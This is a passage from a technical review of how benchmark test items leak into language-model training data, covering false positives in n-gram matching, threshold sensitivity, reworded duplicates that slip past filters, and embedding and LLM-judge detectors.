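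Developers who read their matches by hand have found that the share of false positives varies widely. For *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese model, the developers read all 73 benchmark items that their search had flagged:

- 26 matched on legal boilerplate, such as the name of a statute or the preamble of a law.
- 5 matched on well-known cultural or literary text.
- 23 were past exam questions that exam-preparation websites had republished.
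- 19 overlapped with other datasets at the level of a sentence or paragraph.

At least 31 of the 73 (42%) were therefore coincidences. Even the real overlaps were not independent, since 16 different tests in one benchmark were based on the same paragraph.

*QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a corpus of synthetic science texts, reports that all 190 inspected matches with the reading test SQuAD were judged false positives, but that 17 documents were confirmed to repeat questions from other benchmarks. In the Arabic data for *Jais 3* (2026), verses from the Quran and sayings of the Prophet occur both in the tests and in thousands of ordinary documents, and the most frequent of these overlaps matched 11,485 documents. However, one *Jais 3* scan flagged 1,955 lines, of which the developers kept only 3 as false positives and removed the rest. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026),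 which repeats a 13-gram search under several published rules, attributes its matches on MMLU and two other benchmarks to shared passages and finds no sign that answers had leaked.

Human labels also make it possible to measure precision and recall directly. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, examined 16 collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without seeing any similarity scores. Xin then tested a rule that flagged exact copies, pairs sharing at least 50% of their 13-grams, and pairs with an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7.

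| Rule | Pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 448 from the first group of collections | 100% | 9% |
| Exact copies or shared wording | Same 448 | 18% | 26% |
| Exact copies only | 146 from three other collections | 100% | 7% |
| Exact copies or shared wording | Same 146 | 70% | 30% |

About 18% of the rule's matches were correct in one group and 70% in the other. Many problems in these collections follow a common template with new numbers, and the reviewers did not count a changed problem as a copy. The recall figures are roughly upper bounds, because they include only leaks that at least one of Xin's searches had already found. One of those searches used embeddings, so some of the missed pairs may be reworded copies that no n-gram threshold would catch.

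### How far the threshold moves the headline

An audit usually reports the leaked share of a benchmark as a single number. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *QCBench*, show how much that number depends on the settings. They compared their 350 chemistry questions with 5,006 texts from three other datasets that recent models might have trained on. One check used n-grams of up to 8 words and fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are.

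| Check | Threshold | Questions flagged | Reported leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy matching with n-grams of up to 8 words | 0.5 | 26 | 7.43% |
| Same | 0.6 to 0.9 | 13 | 3.71% |
| N-grams of up to 4 words | 0.5 | 191 | 54.57% |
| Same | 0.6 | 61 | 17.43% |
| Same | 0.7 | 13 | 3.71% |
| Same | 0.8 | 1 | 0.29% |

The fuzzy rate halves between 0.5 and 0.6 and then stays at 3.71% up to 0.9. Above 0.6 the fuzzy matcher finds nothing, and the 13 remaining questions come from the n-gram search, which the fuzzy threshold does not affect. With the shorter n-grams, the reported rate ranges from more than half of the benchmark to a single question.

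The matched phrases include "what is the ph of a" and "the specific heat capacity of water". Xie and colleagues checked the flagged examples that looked most similar and found that none were leaks. So the stable 3.71% does not mean that 13 questions leaked. A rate can stay the same over a range of thresholds because the rule keeps finding the same stock phrases.

A much larger audit shows the same sensitivity on widely used benchmarks. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index to search 46 terabytes of web text for exact strings. They took every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word in a test item and calculated the share that occur in the corpus. Using cut-offs from Llama 2, they called an item clean if the share was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or above, and suspicious in between.

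The reported contamination rate counts only the dirty items. The table also shows the rate with a 20% cut-off, which counts suspicious and dirty items together. DCLM-baseline is a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022, and the other corpus is an unfiltered web crawl from January 2025.

| Benchmark | DCLM, 80% cut-off | DCLM, 20% cut-off | 2025 crawl, 80% cut-off | 2025 crawl, 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
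| SQuAD | 40.1% | 41.0% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.1% | 34.5% | 11.9% | 13.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 31.7% | 32.2% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| MMLU | 27.7% | 41.9% | 13.5% | 25.7% |
| CoQA | 18.4% | 56.0% | 7.4% | 31.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.2% | 23.9% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| OpenbookQA | 15.6% | 16.2% | 14.6% | 15.6% |
| MATH-500 | 3.2% | 12.8% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| GSM8K | 0.4% | 0.9% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Big Bench Hard | 0.1% | 5.5% | 1.4% | 37.1% |
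| HellaSwag | 0% | 34.1% | 0% | 3.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 21.4% |
| HumanEval | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 8.5% |
| AIME 2024 (30 items) | 0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.9% |

On DCLM, the choice of cut-off hardly matters for the two ARC tests of school science questions, since nearly every match covers most of the question. HellaSwag, however, looks either uncontaminated or one-third contaminated, depending on the cut-off. The low thresholds of Singh and colleagues make it unsafe to treat the suspicious items as clean, but they do not prove that 20% is the better cut-off here, because string-coverage and longest-match scores are on different scales.

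Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching page contained. On DCLM, it found both the question and the exact answer for 82.6% of them, and the question without an answer for 10.9%. In the 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. The model classed 1% to 3% as false positives, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in an unrelated list of sentences.

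SQuAD's 40.1% needs more caution than that low error rate suggests. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so many of these matches may be with the original articles.

The rate also depends heavily on which crawl an auditor searches. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which continues the audit, reports that 0.7% of GSM8K was dirty in the 2025-18 crawl, 74.2% in 2025-21 and 7.3% in 2025-26. One popular repost could cause such a jump. In the January 2025 crawl, Xu and colleagues traced most of GSM8K's dirty items to a single dataset that reuses its questions with deliberately faulty solutions. Estimates differ even for that one crawl. Xu and colleagues published rates of 5.5% and 7.6% for GSM8K, and the monitoring page gives 5.0%.

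### Objections to judging a rule by the score

The estimated gain is a correlation, and it may arise because flagged items are easier. A question about a popular subject is more likely to have a match on the web, and a model's training data also contains more about popular subjects. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a search through enough unsuitable rules could select one that flags easy items, but they argue that such a rule would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks.

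Their method of choosing thresholds adds a further bias. They report each gain at the threshold with the highest z-score, and the highest of many noisy values tends to be too high. The method also cannot distinguish a false positive from a leak the model was unable to use. On GSM8K, a lenient search flagged up to about 90% of items for the Pythia models, but those models showed no gain. The matches may have been accidental, or the models may have been too weak to benefit.

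Experiments that change the training data avoid the problem of easy items. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers deliberately added benchmark data during pretraining, and concludes that models do memorise and use it. In one of these studies, leaked translation pairs inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model more than those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Singh and colleagues similarly found that larger models gained more in about half of their comparisons. But because these experiments use known, complete copies, they cannot show whether an 8-token overlap is enough to help a model.

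Even a controlled experiment needs comparable groups of questions. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training data at different rates. After long further training without those answers, the effect was still significant for answers repeated 144 times and for those repeated least often, but not for those in between. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start, which is also a problem when comparing flagged and clean items.

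*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) tests the opposite intervention on a large translated training corpus. Its developers trained one model on the unfiltered data and another on the same data with the documents flagged by an n-gram filter removed. The two models' learning curves tracked each other throughout, so the flagged documents had no measurable effect in that corpus. The experiment does not show the effect of documents that the filter missed, because both models trained on them.

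The original comparison also used old models, Llama 1 and Pythia, which date from 2023. It tested only pretrained models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Later reports generally find smaller gains, but they test small models and do not repeat the search for the best threshold. *IronLLM* (2026) combined a weighted 5-gram search with an embedding search and found little difference between full and clean scores on most benchmarks for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *HRM-Text* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model and counted an item as clean if its overlap was below 20%. On the reading test DROP, the model scored 82.3 overall and 81.1 on the 5,904 clean items. The estimated gain of 1.2 points is small but probably not due to chance (z = 2.53).

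*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) appears to extend the result to more recent models but does not measure it. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, flagged 13.8% of them, and reported an estimated performance gain of 4 points, citing the method of Singh and colleagues. They calculated the gain by multiplying the model's accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed 0.4, without rescoring any clean subset. The estimate is therefore positive whenever the search flags anything, even if the model did worse on the flagged questions.

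## Why reworded test items get through

The edited duck-egg question kept two long runs of its wording. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, gives a version that keeps no long run of the original wording but has the same numbers, steps and answer of 18 dollars.

| Original | Reworded | Longest run shared within the row |
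|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day. | 2 words |
| She eats three for breakfast every morning | She consumes three of them for her morning meal | 1 |
| and bakes muffins for her friends every day with four. | and uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily. | 4 |
| She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily | The remaining eggs are sold at the daily farmers' market | 2 |
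| for $2 per fresh duck egg. | for $2 per egg. | 3 |
| How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market? | What is the daily amount in dollars that she earns at the farmers' market? | 4 |

The longest runs of words that the reworded question shares with the original are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", at four words each. GPT-3's rule requires a match of 13 words in a row. PaLM's rule requires 70% of the question's 45 8-grams to match, and none do. GPT-4's rule requires a 50-character match, but with spaces and symbols removed, the longest shared string is "muffinsforherfriends", at 20 letters. Even the 8-token match that Singh and colleagues recommend finds nothing, because the closing phrase is only six or seven tokens long, counting the apostrophe and question mark.

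Searching for shorter runs of words does not reliably catch the rewording. The invented sentence "She bought muffins for her friends at the farmers' market for $2 per box" has nothing to do with ducks, yet it shares exactly the same three-word and four-word runs with the original question as the rewording does. Any score that measures how much of the test item has a match therefore gives the two texts the same value, and no threshold can separate them. The rewording scores higher only when the search counts pairs of words, and pairs such as "for her" and "at the" occur on almost every page of English.

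Developers know about this gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a Decon search that starts from 8-token matches and acknowledges that it will not find paraphrased or translated items. *MiST* (2026), on models for cybersecurity, still uses GPT-3's match length, discarding a training sample if it shares one 13-gram with a test item. Its normalisation handles changes in punctuation, spacing and capitals, but not changes in wording.

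Reworded text is also becoming more common in training data. A language model had generated about three quarters of the tokens that the K2-Horizon developers kept from Nvidia's web collections, by rephrasing web pages, translating them into English or turning them into questions and answers. If one of those pages quoted a test question, the new version may contain the question in words that no n-gram search would match.

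### Models trained on reworded tests

In 2023, Yang and colleagues measured how much such rewordings can raise a score. They had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks, then fine-tuned two sizes each of Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama, a Llama model for programming, on the reworded questions and answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
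|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |

Both CodeLlama models trained on reworded questions matched or beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. Training on the original questions raised the models' scores to 100 on HumanEval and GSM8K, so most of the benefit survived rewording in mathematics, but rather less did in programming.

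The experiment's conditions were extreme, because the models trained on the reworded test itself and, for MMLU, went through it 16 times. It shows that a model can learn a test from a reworded copy, but the effect could be much smaller in a real corpus, where a few copies are mixed with billions of other documents.

Yang and colleagues also tested a 10-gram search on 200 pairs of questions from each of three MMLU subjects, half of them copies and half random pairs. The search had an F1 between 0.82 and 1 when the copies were word for word, but it found none of the reworded copies, so its F1 was 0. That score is partly due to the design, because the researchers kept only rewordings that a string search could not match. It does not measure how often an ordinary rewording would escape.

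Training on leaked questions can also raise a model's scores on rewordings of them. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing models without access to their data, reports fine-tuning a model on leaked questions from ARC, the school science test, and then testing it on thorough paraphrases whose answer options never appeared in training. Scores on these paraphrases rose by about 24 points more than scores on paraphrases of questions that had not leaked. In a control run with no leaked questions, the effects were 12 to 25 times smaller than those of the planted leaks.

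### Reworded items in public datasets

Yang and colleagues then used a detector with a language model as the judge to search public training datasets for rewordings that nobody had planted.

| Training data | Benchmark | Test items with a reworded copy | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
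| CodeExercise-Python | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 | 7.9% |
| Rosetta Code | HumanEval | 4 | 2.4% |
| MATHInstruct | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| MATH, training split | MATH | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN (one subset) | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | MMLU | 75 | 0.5% |

The Stack, StarCoder-Data and RedPajama are far larger than the samples searched, so the full corpora probably contain copies of more HumanEval items. An OpenAI model wrote the 20,000 programming exercises in CodeAlpaca. One of them asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, as does a HumanEval item. The model may have been trained on HumanEval, or it may just have produced one of the most common exercises in programming courses.

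The MATH row shows how easily two people can write the same question in different words. The test split contains "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the benchmark's own training split contains "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The longest run of words they share is "How many".

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched much more data. They took a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all of its later training data, used embeddings to find the texts closest to each test item, and had a language model judge which were semantic duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the 468 items in a test set from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions.

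The share of CodeForces problems found to have a duplicate depends on how many candidate texts the judge reads for each problem. The share is 28% with only the closest text and 76% with the closest 100, and reading more would probably raise it further. Easier problems are more likely to have a duplicate.

The researchers then ran the published filters on the duplicate pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs (about 125 of 1,150) and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo 3 developers had already used Decon to remove copies from part of this data, so the filters would probably have caught a larger share on raw data. The figures are still the right ones for a developer who wants to know what remains after filtering by wording.

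Spiesberger and colleagues also had a language model sort the duplicates by form.

| Form of duplicate | What the training text contains | CodeForces (1,150 pairs) | MBPP (1,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim restatement | The item almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | The same problem in other words | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Other programming language | The same task and solution, coded in another language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
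| Other natural language | The same problem in, for example, Chinese | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Logical complement | The opposite problem, with the same solution reversed | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | A problem that includes the test item as a special case | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem | Another problem that the same method solves | 63.2% | 42.9% |

About 176 CodeForces pairs are near-verbatim restatements, but all the filters together removed only 125 pairs, so some copies that a reader would recognise at a glance got through. In one pair, about a game in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, the training version keeps the game and the input limits but rewrites the rules as a list. Much of the shared wording is boilerplate, such as "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed 5000". Competition problems often use that line, so a rule loose enough to flag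 this pair because of it would also flag many unrelated problems.

The beginner tasks in MBPP are so common that duplicates can appear in pretraining data without anyone copying the benchmark. One task asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate in the pretraining data is a line of C-style code. That line is wrong because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, so the function returns three quarters of the true volume. The judge still labelled the pair equivalent because it compares tasks and does not check solutions.

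Spiesberger and colleagues think their counts are too low for most current models. They sampled the pretraining data, and Olmo 3's corpus contains relatively little deliberately rephrased text.

### What duplicates do to scores

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They did this for MBPP, a coding benchmark, and two reasoning benchmarks, MuSR and ZebraLogic. The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects, and ZebraLogic consists of "who owns the zebra" logic puzzles. The researchers generated the duplicates themselves. For each MuSR item they wrote a new story around the same clues, in some versions changing details that do not affect the answer. They rephrased the ZebraLogic puzzles, reordered their clues or swapped colours for shapes, and for MBPP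 they wrote different working programs. For comparison, they also trained on texts from Olmo 3's data that were close to the test items by cosine similarity but were not duplicates. Each benchmark had a control, a related test on which scores should rise only if the model had become better at that kind of task in general.

| Benchmark and control | Training data | Half with duplicates in training | Held-out half | Control |
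|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (True Detective) | None | 66.0 (whole test) | | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar texts | 65.3–68.6 (whole test) | | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | 36.9 (whole test) | | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
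| | Similar texts | 22.9 (whole test) | | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | 46.4 (whole test) | | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts | 48.8 (whole test) | | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved about as much on mysteries that did not appear in its training data in any form as on those with duplicates there. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark but not on related ones.

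Because of this pattern, comparing a full benchmark with its clean subset does not reveal the performance gain from leakage. Suppose an auditor found every MuSR duplicate and removed the 125 affected items. With the best-performing kind of duplicate, the model scores 87.5 on those items and 87.9 on the others, so the estimated gain is about −0.2 points, although the model's score on the whole test has risen by nearly 22 points.

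Results on the other two benchmarks were weaker. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised the score, and duplicates that combined all three kinds of change lowered it by more than 8 points. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the held-out puzzles were not new to the model. The held-out MBPP items were not new either, because every MBPP item had a duplicate in the original data.

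### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates the exposure a model would normally get, so Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR experiment with duplicates mixed into ordinary data. They estimated a realistic rate from MBPP, where about 4 in every 10,000 training texts were duplicates of any given test item. They took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which has no MuSR duplicates, and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. For each model type, they trained one model on this mixture, one on the clean data, and one on a mixture with four exact copies of each mystery instead. The table gives the scores on the 125 held-out mysteries after ten passes through the data.

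| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the Olmo result is the weakest (p = 0.037). Halfway through training, the Olmo model with duplicates was no better than the clean one on the held-out items. The final gap is partly due to the clean model's score falling from 57.4 to 51.0, which is about what guessing between two suspects would give. The Qwen models had a significant gain by the halfway point.

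The dose is more realistic for some benchmarks than for others. MBPP's exercises appear in many places, and CodeForces problems had far fewer duplicates. If the mix of forms in the earlier table holds, counting only the closer kinds of MBPP duplicate would also cut the dose from 4 in 10,000 to a little over 2 in 10,000. The 125 mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, which gave the model a lot of practice at one kind of puzzle.

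Other work finds less generalisation from exact copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* concludes that small models, with up to 344 million parameters, memorised the answers when their pretraining data included copies of the MATH test, but did not learn to solve other problems. Spiesberger and colleagues also found no held-out gain from exact copies in Olmo 3 at the realistic dose, but they found one in both Qwen models. They used models at least 20 times larger and trained them on worked reasoning at a later stage, so either difference could explain the contrast.

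### Shared methods and the meaning of leakage

A critic can accept all of these measurements and still object to the word "contamination". In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the training text is a different problem that the same algorithm solves. People ordinarily call it learning when someone takes a method from one problem and uses it on another.

One pair that the judge labelled "related", a looser category, shows why it is hard to decide what counts as leakage. The test problem asks for a colouring of numbered points in which no two connected points share a colour. Two points are connected if the bitwise XOR of their numbers is prime. The training problem is the same except that it uses the difference between the numbers instead of the XOR. The solution to both is to colour each point by its number's remainder after division by 4, because two numbers with the same remainder have a difference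 and an XOR that are divisible by 4 and therefore not prime. A model that has seen this trick has a large advantage on the test problem, as would a student who had done the training problem.

Angulo and colleagues propose identifying direct leakage by asking whether secrecy would have prevented the exposure. Keeping MBPP private would not have kept the sphere function out of the training data, since the function's author had probably never heard of MBPP. By this test, many of the MBPP duplicates are not direct leakage, even when the task is identical. Spiesberger and colleagues accept in an earlier draft, *soft contamination*, that duplicates can arise when people independently reinvent similar exercises. The cause makes little difference to someone reading the score, because the model has trained on the question either way.

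Questions that share a template raise the same difficulty in a simpler setting. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test question in which Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a GSM8K training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both questions ask for the sum of the other two people's present ages, which is 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. Yang and colleagues worry that a model trained on such pairs learns the pattern and fails on problems that don't fit it, but they leave open whether such pairs count as contamination.

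The two questions share the eight-word phrase "What is the sum of the ages of", which is 20% of Emil's 40-word question. That is well above the best longest-match thresholds for GSM8K, so a rule tuned to that benchmark would flag Diane's question but miss the reworded duck-egg question.

Spiesberger and colleagues reply to the critic that training on merely similar texts did not raise MuSR scores and barely changed MBPP scores, so familiarity with the topic does not explain the gains. The controls for MuSR and ZebraLogic also stayed flat, which suggests that the model had not become better at reasoning in general.

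That reply has several weaknesses:

- Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, the control for MuSR. A test that is too hard for the model would stay flat even if its reasoning had improved somewhat. The researchers themselves call the flat controls weak evidence.
- ARC-Challenge asks school science questions, so it is a distant relative of logic puzzles. ZebraLogic also showed no gain from semantic duplicates, so there was little to transfer in the first place.
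- Duplicates of MBPP raised HumanEval from 55.3 to 67.0. This gain of nearly 12 points is larger than the gain on MBPP itself. The earlier draft suggests that the varied solutions forced the model to generalise. If so, part of what the model learned was how to program.
- In a separate comparison on MuSR, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-4.1 mini as the author of the worked reasoning lowered the final scores by about 4 or 5 points. The quality of the teaching accounts for some of the gain.
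- The duplicates in the fine-tuning experiments were close ones, such as a new story around the same clues. Nobody fine-tuned a model on the CodeForces pairs that share only an algorithm. The experiments therefore support counting rewordings as leakage much better than they support counting the 63%.

The share of CodeForces problems with a closer duplicate is below 76%, but the pair counts alone are not enough to calculate it. The 1,150 pairs cover about 355 test problems, so a problem often has several duplicates and still counts if any one of them is close. Cutting the 76% figure by 63% would therefore not give the right share.

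Spiesberger and colleagues also consider a more basic objection, that developers may no longer need models that handle unfamiliar tasks if they can put every common task into the training data. They accept that this may be a reasonable way to build useful systems, but argue that developers should then disclose that test items may resemble the training data. They also doubt that even excellent coverage of familiar tasks would be as useful in practice as the ability to handle new ones.

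## Searching by meaning: embeddings and language-model judges

The audits in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* and by Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded test items with a two-stage search. An embedding search shortlists the training texts closest in meaning to each test item. A language model, called the judge, then reads each shortlisted pair and decides whether the training text is a copy.

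### The two stages

The procedure has three steps:

1. The auditor cuts the training data into chunks and converts every chunk and every test item into an embedding.
2. For each test item, a program computes the cosine similarity with every chunk and keeps the k most similar chunks.
3. The judge receives the test item together with one chunk at a time and answers whether they match.

Yang and colleagues used a small embedding model and GPT-4 as the judge. Users of the released tool can replace either model, according to the blog post *Catch me if you can!* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

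Spiesberger and colleagues used a much larger embedding model, with 8 billion parameters, and chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. For each test item, they took the closest 0.1% of chunks in each of Olmo 3's five training datasets and passed 100 of those to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged.

The choice of k affects the result. Yang and colleagues used k = 1 for at least two of their datasets, CodeAlpaca and FLAN. In the Olmo 3 data, the single closest text was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP items, but for little more than a third of the CodeForces problems that had a duplicate among the closest 100. A search with k = 1 can therefore make a heavily duplicated benchmark look fairly clean.

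The form of the text also affects what the search finds. An embedding represents a whole chunk, so a short question quoted in a long page may barely change it, and the page may not make the shortlist. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the pretraining data for MBPP's questions and solutions separately, but joined them when searching the fine-tuning data, where each prompt comes with its response.

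The judge's prompt determines what counts as leakage. Yang and colleagues asked the judge whether the training text might be a rewording of the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues' MBPP prompt also covers harder tasks that include the test task. Their CodeForces prompt is looser and treats two problems as related if they share a key insight. Two auditors using different prompts could therefore give the same shortlist to the same judge and report very different leakage rates.

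### Why one similarity threshold fails

An auditor can't replace the judge with a single cosine-similarity threshold, because the right threshold varies by subject. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between questions within the same MMLU subject. A threshold of 0.8 suits abstract algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, and lowering it to 0.4 produces many false positives in algebra. Algebra questions probably resemble each other because they use a small vocabulary and a fixed format, like the two group-theory questions that share their answer options.

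Thresholds do not transfer between embedding models either. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for both of their models on MMLU, but on HumanEval they used 0.6 for one model and 0.9 for another. At a threshold of 0.8, UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, flagged only 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had confirmed.

They also measured how the share of true duplicates changes with similarity, using 128,408 pairs from the closest 0.1% of matches. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8 it was only 60–85%, a wide range partly because few pairs score that high. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical cut-off. The judge labelled the pairs, so its errors affect these shares.

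High similarity often reflects a shared topic. Apart from the exact copies, most of the texts closest to ZebraLogic's puzzles were far easier puzzles of the same type. For the MuSR murder mysteries, the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the top matches. Shortlisting by rank would still have given the judge 100 unrelated texts for every mystery.

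Embeddings are still a better basis for a shortlist than shared wording. On duplicates the researchers generated themselves, cosine similarity between embeddings usually separated copies from other pairs better than n-gram overlap or Jaccard similarity.

### Comparing the detectors

Yang and colleagues also tested two embedding models and their own two-stage tool on the same MMLU pairs as the 10-gram search, with 100 copies and 100 random pairs per subject. One embedding model, Multi-QA, does not handle Chinese, and the other is multilingual. The table gives the F1 scores. Random guessing would score 0.5.

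| Subject | Copies | 10-gram | Multi-QA embeddings | Multilingual embeddings | Embeddings plus GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | Word for word | 0.926 | 0.990 | 0.939 | 1 |
| | Reworded in English | 0 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| | Reworded in Chinese | 0 | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology | Word for word | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| | Reworded in English | 0 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
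| | Reworded in Chinese | 0 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history | Word for word | 0.816 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1 |
| | Reworded in English | 0 | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| | Reworded in Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

For HumanEval, they rewrote the Python solutions or translated them into C and JavaScript. They replaced the multilingual model with embeddings from CodeLlama.

| Copies | 10-gram | CodeLlama embeddings | Multi-QA embeddings | Embeddings plus GPT-4 judge |
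|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 1 | 0.966 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Rewritten in Python | 0 | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| Translated into C | 0 | 0.438 | 0.774 | 0.974 |
| Translated into JavaScript | 0 | 0.503 | 0.788 | 0.980 |

An F1 score hides which kind of error a detector made, but for the embedding models it is possible to work back to the counts. An exact copy has the same embedding as the original, so its similarity is 1 and the detector flags all 100. In the word-for-word rows, only false positives can lower the score. If the detector flags f of the 100 random pairs, then

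F1 = 200 ÷ (200 + f)

The multilingual model's F1 of 0.939 on algebra gives f = 13 false positives. If every row uses the same random pairs, the number of copies found, c, follows from F1 = 2c ÷ (c + f + 100).

| Test and embedding model | Random pairs flagged (of 100) | Reworded copies found (of 100) | Translated copies found (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, Multi-QA | 2 | 99 | 10 |
| Algebra, multilingual | 13 | 99 | 100 |
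| Sociology, Multi-QA | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Sociology, multilingual | 0 | 97 | 100 |
| US history, Multi-QA | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| US history, multilingual | 2 | 6 | 99 |
| HumanEval, Multi-QA | 3 | 91 | 65 in C, 67 in JavaScript |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 7 | 88 | 30 in C, 36 in JavaScript |

The multilingual model found 99 of the Chinese history questions but only 6 of the English rewordings. Yang and colleagues note that the model does poorly on the subject, but they do not explain why it found so many more of the Chinese versions.

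In the table, one of the embedding models had a higher F1 score than the two-stage tool in four of the six MMLU rows with reworded questions, which contradicts the blog post's claim that the tool scored highest in all cases. The judge flagged no random pairs, but it missed about 11 of the 100 reworded sociology questions. Its advantage is consistency, since its F1 score never fell below 0.94 and an auditor cannot know in advance which embedding model will fail on which subject.

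All of these scores overstate how well the detectors would work on a real corpus, because half of the pairs in each test are copies. In a real corpus, nearly all pairs are unrelated, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags. The judge flagged none of the 400 random pairs (100 from each MMLU subject and 100 from HumanEval), but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

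### How often a judge is wrong

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge on 190 pairs they labelled by hand. The table gives the share of pairs in each category that the judge classified as duplicates.

| Human label | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
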